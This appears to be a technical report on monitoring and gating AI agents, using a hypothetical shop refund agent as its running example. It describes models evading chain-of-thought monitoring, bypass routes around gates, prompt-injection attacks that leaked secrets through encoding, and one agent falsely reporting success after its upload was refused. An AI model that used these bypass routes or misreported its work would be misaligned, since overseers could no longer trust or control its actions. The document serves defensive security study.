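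Developers can avoid this by keeping the chain of thought away from the graders, so that the score never depends directly on it. OpenAI aims to do this, but it found that graders did see the reasoning in some of the training of recent models. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the outside AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses this finding and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI's tests left it less worried about these incidents, though it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make reasoning less informative. The incidents therefore don't demonstrate the harm in the refund example, but that harm is still a reason for caution.

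Monitorability has declined. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time didn't appear to reduce it meaningfully. But in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI also tested whether models could change how they reason when instructed to. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7% (Financial Express, *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*). In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning, which would leave a monitor with only the tool calls.

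The trend seems to have continued. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests the next version evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's overview gives no cause for Astra's decline, so the decline isn't evidence that graders had access to the reasoning. One possible cause is recurrent depth, a technique in which a model passes its internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. OpenAI attributes little or none of the decline to this. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the release, doubts that assessment.

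The evidence for the decline in Astra's monitorability comes largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra behaves worse. OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But to the extent that these flags depend on the model's reasoning, they become harder to interpret as monitorability falls, because a low count could reflect either good behaviour or hidden misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that effective monitoring depends on monitorability, which the company now evaluates during training and before deployment.

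### Does a monitor need the agent's context?

The main objection to this separation, that a monitor with less context makes more mistakes, is partly right. A monitor shown a $75 refund on a $60 order can't detect that an employee promised the customer $15 for postage. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation in auto mode, where the classifier can't determine whether the agent, when it cancels a computing job whose number the user never mentioned, found that number in a search or invented it.

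However, a monitor can get more context without getting it from the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the classifier rules on where data may go and more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. A persuasive explanation from the agent can't change these facts. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

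The shop can therefore decide what to share by asking who wrote it.

| Context | Who writes it | How the monitor can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | The shop | In full, as the standard for judging actions |
| Orders, payments and deliveries | The shop's systems, the payment provider and the courier | By looking them up itself |
| Tool calls | The agent | In full, as the actions to judge |
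| The source of a value, such as an order number | The harness | As a label, without the surrounding text |
| The ticket | The customer | As a claim to check against the records |
| Explanations and reasoning | The agent | To raise an alarm, never to cancel one |

The last row lets the shop use the chain of thought without letting the agent persuade the monitor to allow an action. It applies NVIDIA's rule for risk signals to the agent's own words. One monitor can judge the actions without seeing the reasoning, while another reads the reasoning and can raise alarms but not cancel them. Anthropic considers the two complementary. The first may catch a model that hides its reasons but attempts an action that breaks a rule, while the second may detect a model's intention from its reasoning even when its actions look harmless.

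Context does not guarantee good decisions either. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and, once in each session, replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused, although they had followed the session. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so using both would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that inattention was a bigger problem than missing information. They were working in a test environment, though, and an employee guarding the shop's own money may be more careful.

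Self-checks are worth having because the agent has the most context. Before it sends a refund, the refund agent can compare the amount with the order again, or check that it looked up both of the orders it planned to. These checks take little extra work and catch slips. They are much less likely to catch a misreading of the ticket, because the agent will probably read it the same way again. An attacker whose text has taken over the agent also controls the check.

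The shop should therefore treat a self-check as part of the agent and measure the two together. If the agent makes a wrong refund on 4% of tickets and the self-check lowers this to 3%, wrong refunds on 3% of tickets are left for the gate and the monitor to catch. Even if the same check caught 90% of errors planted in a benchmark, the shop couldn't assume it would cut the agent's own error rate from 4% to 0.4%.

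## How does a request-flow diagram reveal tool calls that skip the gate?

A gate can only check the actions that reach it, so even a very low miss rate doesn't rule out a bypass. To find a bypass, the shop has to look at the connections around the gate, and drawing them is the easiest way to do so.

### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

Security engineers usually draw these connections as a data-flow diagram. There is no standard notation, but according to Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, all styles share four kinds of element:

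- processes, which do something with data
- data stores, such as a database or a file
- external entities, which interact with the system but aren't part of it
- data flows, the arrows between the other elements

Many diagrams also include trust boundaries. *The analysis approach of ThreatGet* (2021) describes a boundary as separating logically or physically distinct components, and also as a possible marker of different privilege levels. In the shop's diagram, the harness is a process, the order database is a data store, the payment provider is an external entity, and a trust boundary runs between the provider and everything on the shop's server.

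These diagrams are a common starting point for threat modelling, in which engineers work out what could go wrong with a system, preferably before they build it. The best-known method is Microsoft's STRIDE, named after six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts consider which threats apply to each element of the diagram, such as information disclosure for a data store.

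A bypass is easy to miss unless the whole route is examined, because each element on the route may look harmless by itself. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) make a similar criticism of early threat modelling in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, noting that it often lists individual threats without connecting them into a path from an entry point to the attacker's goal. A request-flow diagram is a data-flow diagram that focuses on those paths. It includes every component and connection through which an agent's decision can turn into an effect.

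### The gate-removal test

The test depends on what counts as an arrow. An arrow runs from A to B if A can make B act, or if A can change something that B later reads and acts on. Whether anyone has ever used the connection doesn't matter. With this rule, the operator can do the following:

1. List the protected effects as changes in the world, such as "money leaves the shop's account" rather than "the refund tool runs".
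2. For each effect, draw every component that can cause it.
3. Add whatever leads to those components: credentials and the places that store them, network routes, shared files, sub-agents, scheduled jobs, and fallbacks that run when something else fails.
4. Mark the gate that checks this effect.
5. Delete the gate and its arrows from the drawing.
6. Look for a route from the agent to the effect. Any that remains is a bypass.

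It helps to work backwards from the effect, such as a payment. Engineers who start from the agent tend to draw only the tools it is supposed to use. If they start from the payment provider, they have to ask what else can send it instructions.

If two gates are supposed to check every refund, the engineer should delete them from the diagram one at a time. Any route to the refund tool that remains when only the first gate is deleted avoids that gate, even if it passes through the second. If such a route exists, multiplying the two gates' miss rates gives the wrong combined miss rate, even if the gates fail independently, because the first gate never checks refunds that take this route.

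Step 4 needs some care because agent frameworks have features that look like gates. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examines LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three packages for building agents. Such frameworks commonly control which tools the agent has and the form of their arguments, but the default paths in these three leave the developer to decide whether a particular call is authorised. In the paper's demonstration, a framework sent an unauthorised payout to a mock payment service, while a check at the tool call blocked an identical payout. A list of permitted tools therefore doesn't count as a gate on refunds.

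### Drawing the refund agent

Suppose the shop's refund tool sends every request through a gate with a $100 limit. The harness keeps the payment key in memory, and the Python tool runs inside the harness because that was quickest to set up.

The engineer starts with the payment provider, which acts on any request that carries a valid key. Python code inside the harness can read the key, and the server has an open network connection, so the diagram has an arrow from the Python tool to the provider. When the engineer deletes the gate from the diagram, the route from the model through the Python tool to the provider remains.

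The shop moves the gate and the key to a separate machine, and the Python tool into a sandbox that denies network access by default. Hiding the key in another part of the same program wouldn't be enough. *Agenra* protects its monitor with a boundary inside one Python process, but according to the paper, this doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code.

The shop needs both changes. If it only cut off the network, a script could still read the key, and the agent could email it to an attacker who requests refunds from his own computer. If it only moved the key, a script could still use any other payment credential left on the server.

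The request-flow diagram doesn't show that the original route needed both a readable key and an open network. Nagaraja and Bahsi record such conditions in attack-defence trees. These trees join an attacker's steps with "and", "or" and "and then", and attach each defence to the step it makes harder. In their model of a healthcare assistant, many attacks passed through a few shared points, so a control at one of them would weaken several attacks.

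The engineer then checks again and notices that the provider's website lists two active keys, but the drawing shows only one. The other belongs to a scheduled job that is older than the agent. When the shop recalls a product, an employee puts a list of refunds in a shared folder, and the job sends the refunds to the provider at night. The Python tool saves its reports in the same folder.

The table lists the arrows for refunds, including the three that the first drawing missed.

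| From | To | What makes it possible | After the first repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Refund gate | The refund tool | Remains |
| Refund gate | Payment provider | The payment key, for refunds up to $100 | Remains |
| Model | Python tool | A tool call | Remains |
| Python tool | Payment provider | A readable key and an open network | Gone |
| Python tool | Shared folder | Permission to save reports | Remains |
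| Shared folder | Nightly job | The job reads the list of refunds | Remains |
| Nightly job | Payment provider | A second payment key | Remains |

Without the two rows that contain the gate, a route still runs from the model through the Python tool, the shared folder and the nightly job to the provider. A script with no key or network connection can add a $900 refund to the list, and the job will pay it that night.

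The simplest fix is to give the Python tool its own folder. The shop could also send the job's refunds through the gate, but this wouldn't be enough by itself, because the gate would receive a request from the nightly job, whose rules presumably allow large refunds, and could not detect that the agent had written the line.

The agent can also get a refund by emailing an employee who can issue one on the provider's website. If the employee looks up the order before paying, the engineer can mark him as another gate, but if he just does what the agent's emails ask, he is part of a bypass.

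The gate-removal test finds only routes around the gate. After the test, the engineer should put the gate back and look at the arrows that lead into it. For example, an arrow from the Python tool to the order database would mean that the gate's evidence isn't independent of the agent.

### Eleven bypasses in an audited system

Li and colleagues carried out a similar audit of SpecHarness, their system for deciding when an agent's work is complete. SpecHarness can also block some actions in advance. It claims to do so reliably for a protected action *a* only if

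¬∃p [Reachable(p) ∧ EffectEq(p, a) ∧ BypassesAuth(p, a)]

In words, the agent must not be able to reach any path *p* that has an effect equivalent to *a* and avoids the authorisation of *a*. A refund made by a script or the nightly job is equivalent to one made through the refund tool. Whether store credit is also equivalent is less obvious, and somebody has to decide before the audit, because the condition only covers effects that someone has identified as equivalent.

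For each group of actions that SpecHarness might block, the team drew a graph of the tools, wrappers, subprocess interfaces and file stores available to the agent. (A subprocess is a program that another program starts.) They then ran 1,628 stress tests and found a bypass in 11 of them.

| Class of test | Tests | Bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| Subprocesses | 132 | 4 |
| Handling of file paths | 264 | 3 |
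| Alternate paths | 176 | 2 |
| Fallback paths | 176 | 2 |
| Direct access | 220 | 0 |
| Malformed requests | 220 | 0 |
| Permission tokens with the wrong scope | 220 | 0 |
| Outdated permission tokens | 220 | 0 |

An audit that tried only direct access, malformed requests and invalid tokens would have run 880 tests and found no bypasses. The overall bypass rate of 0.7% isn't very informative, because an attacker who finds one working bypass can use it every time. The list of places to repair is more useful.

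Li and colleagues responded by narrowing their claim. They excluded every path or group of actions with an unresolved bypass from the actions that SpecHarness promises to block in advance. If the effects of an excluded action are isolated and observable, SpecHarness checks them afterwards. Of the 250 mandatory requirements that it enforces on the SkillsBench tasks, it can enforce 110 before the action and checks the other 140 after it. (The 11 bypasses don't account for all 140, because tests and requirements are different units.)

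Checking afterwards works for tasks that produce files, because the system can reject a bad file before anyone uses it. It is much less useful for refunds. If the shop can't close a bypass to the payment provider, it would do better to take the tool away from the agent until it can.

The guarantee also depends on the graph. The guarantee doesn't cover undeclared external channels, compromised trusted components or effects outside the environment the system can observe. The nightly job could easily be an undeclared channel. If nobody had noticed the second payment key, an equally careful audit of the shop would have tested every route on the diagram and still missed the job.

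### What a diagram leaves out

Some connections are hard to see even for the people who wrote the software. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) points out that agent frameworks can hide relationships behind tool wrappers, plugins, remote MCP tools and functions registered only at runtime. An engineer who draws the diagram from the documentation will probably miss some of these relationships. The paper's program, AgentSecGraph, is designed to recover them from the source code.

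Tools can also do more than their names suggest. A tool called "export report" might accept any web address as its destination, which would let it send the customer list anywhere. *Agenra* relies on the application's developer to ensure that tools perform only their declared effects. The arrows on a diagram should therefore show what a tool's process has permission to do, including which files, networks and accounts it can reach.

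The shop could check the drawing against a week's record of its tools' system calls, which the gate built by Joos and Pradel intercepts. A connection to an unknown address would mean that the drawing is missing an arrow. Finding no such connections would be weaker evidence that the drawing is complete, since a tool may have abilities that nobody used that week.

Even a correct diagram goes out of date when someone adds a tool or opens a network port. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes that a language model regenerate the threat model whenever the system gains a component, and that people review the result at their next session. The tool is still a plan, tested only in an early trial with ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo on a simple application. The shop could get much of the benefit without a language model by keeping its arrows in a file, as in the table above. A short program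 could then repeat the gate-removal test after every change, although somebody would still have to add the new arrows.

### Do diagrams help analysts?

The best evidence that diagrams help people analyse an application's security comes from an experiment by Schneider and colleagues. They gave 24 master's students the source code of two similar web applications and six questions about each, such as whether every service that handles business logic checks that incoming requests are authorised. Each student analysed one application with a diagram and the other without. The average score was 6.75 out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it, a 41% improvement, and students did better with the diagram on every question.

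This result is about reading a good diagram. A program had extracted the diagrams from the source code, annotated them with security features and linked their elements to the relevant lines of code. Some questions were therefore close to what the annotations showed. The students didn't have to draw anything, and nobody tested whether they would notice a missing arrow, which is the main risk for the shop.

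Students who said they used the links to the code were also much better at pointing to correct evidence for their answers. They chose whether to use the links, so more careful students may account for part of this difference. Still, linking each arrow to the code or setting behind it takes little work and lets a second person check the diagram.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which STRIDE took a lot of time and analysts missed threats. It also cites a 2025 study by Mbaka and others in which written descriptions of the system and the threats were sometimes more useful than the diagram for checking an analysis.

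Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, observe that threat analysis has no agreed definition of "done" and no guarantee of completeness, so analysts keep going back over the same material. It is easier to know when to stop the gate-removal test, because it ends when no route remains on the drawing, but the test doesn't show whether the drawing itself is complete.

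Lists of AI-specific threats haven't filled the gap so far. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three threat-modelling methods designed for AI systems to a company's software for processing customer emails and writing market reports. The diagram of the software had 10 processes, 3 of which used language models, along with 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. They compared the results with a widely used list of ten risks for applications built on language models. Two of the three methods identified prompt injection, but none identified excessive agency, the risk that the system gives the model more power than it needs.

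The analysis covers only one system, and the authors decided which threats matched which risks. They examined only the processes that use a language model and the flows directly into and out of them. In the shop, the same limit would include the Python tool's output but leave out the nightly job that acts on it.

### Can software find the missing routes?

One approach is to have AI models read the diagram. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe tool use. Three models that can read images each list the threats they find in the diagram, and a fourth model combines their lists.

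The evidence for ASTRIDE is thin. The paper calls the system accurate but supports this only with examples and training curves. It doesn't report how many threats the system finds or how many of its warnings are wrong. In one example, a model found one threat before training and three afterwards. The team trained the three models on about 1,200 automatically generated examples and noted signs of overfitting, meaning that a model has learned its training examples too closely to do as well on new ones. A program that sees only the drawing also can't be relied on to find a route that the engineer left out.

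Programs that read source code don't have this limitation. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists several such programs for agents. One checks the structure of workflow graphs extracted from code, and another traces calls across tools to find exposed data. The paper adds a check for loops that can repeat a costly or state-changing action without a limit. On the shop's drawing, such a loop would be a ring of arrows that includes the refund tool.

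The most detailed of these audits is ClawAudit, from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*. It examines OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer and can use the shell, files, browser and stored passwords. Every part of OpenClaw runs with the user's full privileges, so no internal boundary stops a fault in one part from spreading to the others.

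The team used a data-flow diagram to find three main trust boundaries: where user input enters the agent, where the agent hands work to tools, and where it connects to the network. At each boundary, they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component sits in between. They combined the answers with STRIDE to get five categories of weakness, such as poor isolation and missing authorisation. They then wrote search rules for each category in two code-scanning programs, Semgrep and CodeQL.

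The rules were written from 229 reports of vulnerabilities in OpenClaw published before April 2026 and tested on 217 published later.

| Scanner | Later vulnerabilities detected with general rules | With ClawAudit's rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

These figures are generous, because a vulnerability counted as detected if a rule raised a warning anywhere in a file that the developers later changed to fix it. Several of ClawAudit's rules are broad, and a rule that warns about many files will sometimes flag the right one by accident. On the current version of OpenClaw, the new rules produced 3,473 warnings in Semgrep and 3,756 in CodeQL. The authors inspected 25 from each, and only 6 of the 50 matched a real instance of the weakness. None of the six came from the three rules the authors single out for their high volume. All six came from narrow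 rules, so an operator with little time should start with those.

Two of the six concerned a sandbox that is off by default and an authorisation function that allows requests by default. A diagram would show neither problem, because the sandbox and the gate would both appear in the right place. Zhang and colleagues describe permission checks that run only after the action has taken effect. A diagram with the gate on the right arrow doesn't reveal this either.

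However, the rules did worse when the code was wrong only in relation to what someone intended. An incomplete blocklist, for instance, looks the same as a complete one, and the two scanners detected only 37.5% and 50% of these cases even with the new rules. The fault in the shop's nightly job is hard to detect for the same reason. The job correctly pays the refunds on a list, and the Python tool correctly saves its reports, but both use the same folder. To recognise this as a fault, someone has to know that only employees should be able to add to the list.

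## Which of an agent's actions do deployed controls check?

A system diagram or a code scan shows where a control should work. To find out which actions it actually checks, an operator could run the system, carry out a fixed set of actions and compare the control's records with what the system did. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) presents a tool for this and uses it on several existing controls.

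With the harness's own permissions and a gateway both switched on, 8 of 15 test actions took effect without any check. A control in the kernel, the core of the operating system that carries out every file and network operation, also missed 8 of the 15, but only one action escaped both setups.

### Fifteen paths to an effect

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which a model's output can lead to an effect. They fall roughly into five groups:

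- **Work inside or next to the harness.** A tool can compute something in the harness's memory, read and write files directly from the harness's process, or start another program.
- **Calls to tool servers.** These can travel over HTTP, through a pipe to a server on the same machine, through another local channel, or from inside another tool.
- **Other network traffic.** Code can open a connection itself or go through a helper program on the same machine.
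- **Work that happens later or elsewhere.** A background process can outlive the tool call that started it, a scheduler can run a job at night, and a sub-agent can take over a task.
- **Effects without a tool call.** Some harnesses act directly on the model's text. A harness can also request a document from a tool server instead of an action, and a server can send a request back to the harness.

The team chose these fifteen paths in discussion with two AI models, which proposed and reviewed candidates. The list is a sensible checklist, but it may be incomplete.

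### What each placement should cover

Toyoda and colleagues describe eight placements for a control and work out which paths cross each one. The last column below counts only the paths that a placement should check regardless of how the operator connects the parts.

| Placement | What the control can read | Paths checked, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| No control | Nothing | 0 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | The content of each request | 1 |
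| The same, plus a block on other outgoing traffic | The same | 1 |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | The same | 3 |
| The harness's own permissions | Tool name, arguments and session | 5 |
| Harness permissions plus the HTTP gateway | Both of the above | 5 |
| A policy engine inside the harness | The values of the arguments | 5 |
| The kernel | Files, network addresses and the history of processes | 13 |

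A control in the kernel cannot check a tool that works only in the harness's memory, and it checks a scheduled job only if the job later triggers something the control monitors.

In the matrix, five paths bypass every control placed above the kernel: direct file and network operations by the harness's process, traffic through a local helper, scheduled jobs, background processes, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. For example, if the refund agent leaves a script running in the background, the harness may check the command that starts the script but not what the script does an hour later.

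These figures come from analysis, and the entry for direct file operations is doubtful. The paper's example is the editing tool in Claude Code, but it acknowledges that such an edit begins with a tool call. Claude Code's permission checks act on tool calls, so in that harness four paths probably escape the checks instead of five.

Most existing products are placed where they can check only a narrow range of an agent's actions. Toyoda and colleagues sorted several dozen systems by placement, relying on documentation alone for many of them. Gateways were the largest group, and almost none of the systems ran in the kernel.

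### What the test runs recorded

The measurements use 15 actions. Seven are calls to tool servers, and the other eight write files, start processes, read credentials or open network connections. A program feeds the same actions to a real harness in each run, with no language model involved, so differences between runs come from the control.

Each run compares two sources. One is the control's own record of its decisions, which Toyoda and colleagues treat as a claim. The other is Tracee, a separate sensor that records what the kernel did and that the control can't alter. An action counts as

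- checked, if the control made a decision about it
- bypassed, if it took effect and the control made no decision
- prevented, if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocked it.

A refusal counts only if Tracee confirms that the effect never happened. Before each run, the program sends an action that the policy must refuse and waits until the control refuses it. Otherwise, a control still starting up would look like one with a bypass.

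The HTTP gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checked only the HTTP tool calls. Blocking other outgoing traffic stopped the two direct network actions, and putting the local tool servers behind the gateway let it check the remaining tool calls. The harness's own permissions checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. Adding the HTTP gateway to those permissions still left the eight actions unchecked.

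For the kernel placement, the team used another group's policy engine, described in *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It attaches its checks to kernel operations such as starting a program, opening a file or making a connection. The engine checked seven of the 15 actions and refused one by killing a newly started process. It missed all seven tool calls and one message sent over UDP, which needs no connection first.

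The 13 paths are a theoretical upper limit, and a real product may check far fewer, which matters to anyone buying one. According to the matrix, a control in the kernel can check tool calls over HTTP and local pipes. The control tested didn't check any, because none of the points where it attaches covers them. Toyoda and colleagues say that their runs confirmed the derived outcomes for the actions they tested, but this overstates the agreement for the kernel control.

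A second mismatch is that the matrix lists harness permissions as checking programs that a tool starts, but in the runs the actions that started processes went unchecked. The paper assigns its test actions to only four paths, which don't include the path for starting a program, and it has no measurements for the other eleven. It may be counting the actions that started processes as direct operations by the harness, but it doesn't explain this.

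Within those limits, a second harness, OpenClaw, gave the same counts with the HTTP gateway, and the five placements tried on two types of processor gave the same counts on both. The kernel control, however, failed to load on two other kernel versions that the team tried. If the shop relied on this control, a routine system update could stop it from loading, so the agent shouldn't start until the control has refused a test action.

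An action also counts as "checked" even if the control makes the wrong decision, so a gateway that approves every fraudulent refund would score as well in this test as one that refuses them all.

### Seeing the operation or knowing what it means

The kernel covers the most paths but has the least information about each action. Its record might show that a process opened a certain file, while the harness's record shows that the agent called a file-reading tool, along with the call's arguments and session. The kernel's record also mixes the agent's activity with that of every other program on the machine. *AgentSight* (2025), a monitoring tool that combines both kinds of record, calls the distance between an agent's intent and its low-level actions a semantic gap.

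A kernel control can detect a connection to the payment provider, but it doesn't record the content of the request, so it can't distinguish a $60 refund from a $600 one. A rule about refund amounts therefore has to be enforced in the harness or in a gateway that reads the request.

A control in the harness has the opposite weakness, because it can interpret a request correctly and still fail to predict what the action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a compiled tool. Auto mode allowed the command, which the user had requested, but the tool also overwrote one of the project's source files. In a second case, a requested database update also deleted three tables.

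The paper's remedy is to run the command in a sandbox first and show the approver a short report of its effects. In the second case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to block the command. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record. This works when the effects stay inside the sandbox, but the shop can't try out a payment this way unless the payment provider offers a test mode.

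Joos and Pradel combine the two views while the command is running. Whenever a tool starts, the harness sends their system-call gate the tool's description and the model's stated reason for using it. The judge then evaluates each file or network operation in that context. This makes its evidence less independent of the agent, which wrote the stated reason.

An effect is harder to link to the request that caused it when it comes much later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an agent writes a script and adds an hourly job to the system's scheduler. An hour later, the scheduler runs the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. A log of tool calls shows the agent writing the script and scheduling the job, but not what happens when the script runs. A log of system activity shows all of these events but can't link them to the original request.

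The tool labels each exchange with the model and stores the label in the kernel. The label passes to any process the agent starts, any file that process writes, and any program that later opens or runs that file. In the test, the label linked the late connection to the exchange in which the agent wrote the script.

Bao and colleagues report only two such cases. They haven't measured how often labels spread to programs that shouldn't have them or fail to spread to programs that should. Their tool also observes actions without blocking them, so the shop would learn where a midnight refund came from only after the money had gone. The tool slowed the three tasks they timed by 4.5% to 8%.

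Zheng and colleagues' system, ActPlane, uses similar labels to stop actions. One of its rules stops an attempt to commit code unless the tests have passed since the last edit. They built 114 violations of 38 such rules, some made directly through a tool call and others hidden in a script or behind a harmless-looking command. ActPlane detected 77.2% of them, while three controls that work on tool calls detected 34% to 40%. Most of the difference came from the hidden violations.

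This seems to conflict with the other team's runs, in which ActPlane missed every tool call. The results probably differ because Zheng and colleagues tested commands that ran on the same machine, where starting a program triggers one of ActPlane's checks. A request to a tool server can leave through an ordinary connection, and the server then carries it out.

The same experiment showed that refusals from a control in the kernel need to include an explanation. When the control simply denied the action, the agent went on to comply with the rule after 31.4% of detections. When the refusal also stated the broken rule and a way to comply, such as running the tests first, the agent did so after 97.7%. The gate built by Millstone and colleagues withholds the reason for a refusal to avoid leaks, but an instruction to run the tests reveals very little.

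### Which controls fill each other's gaps

A kernel control and harness permissions complement each other best. According to the matrix, together they cover every path except possibly the scheduled job, where coverage depends on what the kernel control monitors. Pairing harness permissions with an HTTP gateway makes more information available for policy checks but does not guarantee coverage of any additional path.

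Harness permissions checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions. Neither checked the UDP message, but the block on outgoing traffic stopped it in another run. These results suggest that the three controls together would have checked or blocked every test action. Nobody has run them together, though, and controls can behave differently in combination.

The table understates the value of blocking outgoing traffic, because the block doesn't evaluate anything and so adds nothing to the count of checked paths. The shop's Python tool has no reason to contact the payment provider, so blocking the connection is better than evaluating it.

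In these results, no test action gets a decision from both the harness and the kernel control, so each covers actions the other misses, but neither backs up the other. For example, if the harness wrongly allows a refund, the kernel control won't catch it.

### A claim of complete mediation, corrected

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026), a single-author preprint, counts 59 paths in its revised version, 43 of which go through the gate. It originally claimed that the gate checked all 123 paths, but Son has since withdrawn that claim. Vendors and researchers often claim that their gates check everything.

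Son's gate runs in the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. Putting it there makes sense because many safety checks are libraries that run in the same process as the agent. Code in that process can skip the library, replace its main function or change its verdict from "refuse" to "allow", even if the library has no bugs. The counts for harness permissions in the previous sections are based on the assumption that nobody does this.

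| Kind of path | Total | Through the gate | Read-only, or touches nothing protected | Reaches something protected without a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions offered to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

According to Son, ten of the 16 missing paths don't need a check. The other six do, including those for sending messages and changing stored values.

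Son compiled the list of paths and tested them on his own system, using trial evaluations instead of real calls for the 20 tools. No separate sensor confirmed the result, whereas Tracee did so for guardscope. The corrected count is more credible than the first, mainly because Son names the gaps, but it covers only the paths he knew about.

The same preprint shows that a control can check an action and still decide wrongly. On 101 tool calls that Son wrote and labelled, the full gate let through 7 of the 37 dangerous calls and refused 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language model that judges each call, it let through 27 of the 37 dangerous calls.

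### When one control overrides another

Two controls can each work as designed and still let harm through when connected. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Guda, 2026) studies a coding agent that sometimes has to upload a status report. A guard reads each proposed tool call and checks where a request is going. A sandbox cuts off the network and makes important files read-only. The sandbox would also block the legitimate upload, so a mediator outside it sends any request that the guard has approved.

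Singh and Guda's attacks hide instructions in files that the agent reads. In some attacks, the agent is instructed to include a secret in a message to the approved service. Singh and Guda measured the outcome without using the controls' logs. They planted a fresh marker as the secret in every run, recorded everything that arrived at two local test servers, and compared the files before and after. They counted it as harm if the secret arrived, the agent contacted the wrong server, or a protected file changed.

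| Controls | Harm, first set of attacks | Harm, larger set | Harmless tasks completed, first set | Harmless tasks completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 6 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 8 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 4 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a search for secrets | 0 of 14 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |

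The sandbox alone stopped all the harm that Singh and Guda could observe, but it also stopped every upload that the tasks required. Adding the mediator allowed uploads again, including ones that leaked data. The sandbox was therefore less safe with the guard and the mediator than on its own, because uploads it would have blocked now went through if the guard approved them. The stack missed harmful uploads as often as the guard did. The gate-removal test would have found this, since the route through the mediator remains when the sandbox is deleted from the drawing.

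The guard had access to the whole message, but its rule checked only the destination. In the last row of the table, the mediator also refused any message that contained a full line from a file of secrets. Both remaining leaks came from one task, where the agent sent the secret's value without the name that precedes it on the line, so no full line matched. In a separate test, the agent got past this search by encoding the secret.

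An independent record is better evidence than the controls' own logs, but it too detects only what it can recognise. In that separate test, the record missed three encoded secrets, which were found only when the messages were decoded afterwards. Counting them raised the number of harmful runs with the guard alone from 2 of 6 to 4 of 6.

A follow-up of 80 runs replaced the home-made guard and sandbox with two products, SafeAgents and OpenShell. The mediator again delivered the secret in both runs of the encoded attack. Twelve runs had no valid result because the guard's judge model failed to produce a readable verdict, and the guard refused the action, as a control that fails closed should. When those requests were replayed, the judge again used up its limit of 256 tokens before answering. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it gave a verdict every time. Someone reading only a log of refusals could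 have mistaken the judge's failures for deliberate refusals.

These are small experiments with one local model, hand-written attacks that don't adapt, and two runs of each task. Even for the tested attacks, 0 harmful runs in 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. But one leak is enough to show that a message sent to an approved destination can still contain data that shouldn't be shared.

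Singh and Guda then had the mediator accept only a few exact public messages. This blocked both attacks, but also both legitimate uploads, because the agent had typed a backslash and the letter n where the rule expected a line break. After all four refusals, the agent reported that it had published the message. A revised rule that accepted either form let both uploads through and still blocked both attacks. The revised rule covers a single public message, which is far simpler to check than free text. A refund is closer to the single message than to free text, because it has only a few fixed fields.

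## Do the approval and stop controls inside agent frameworks stop the action?

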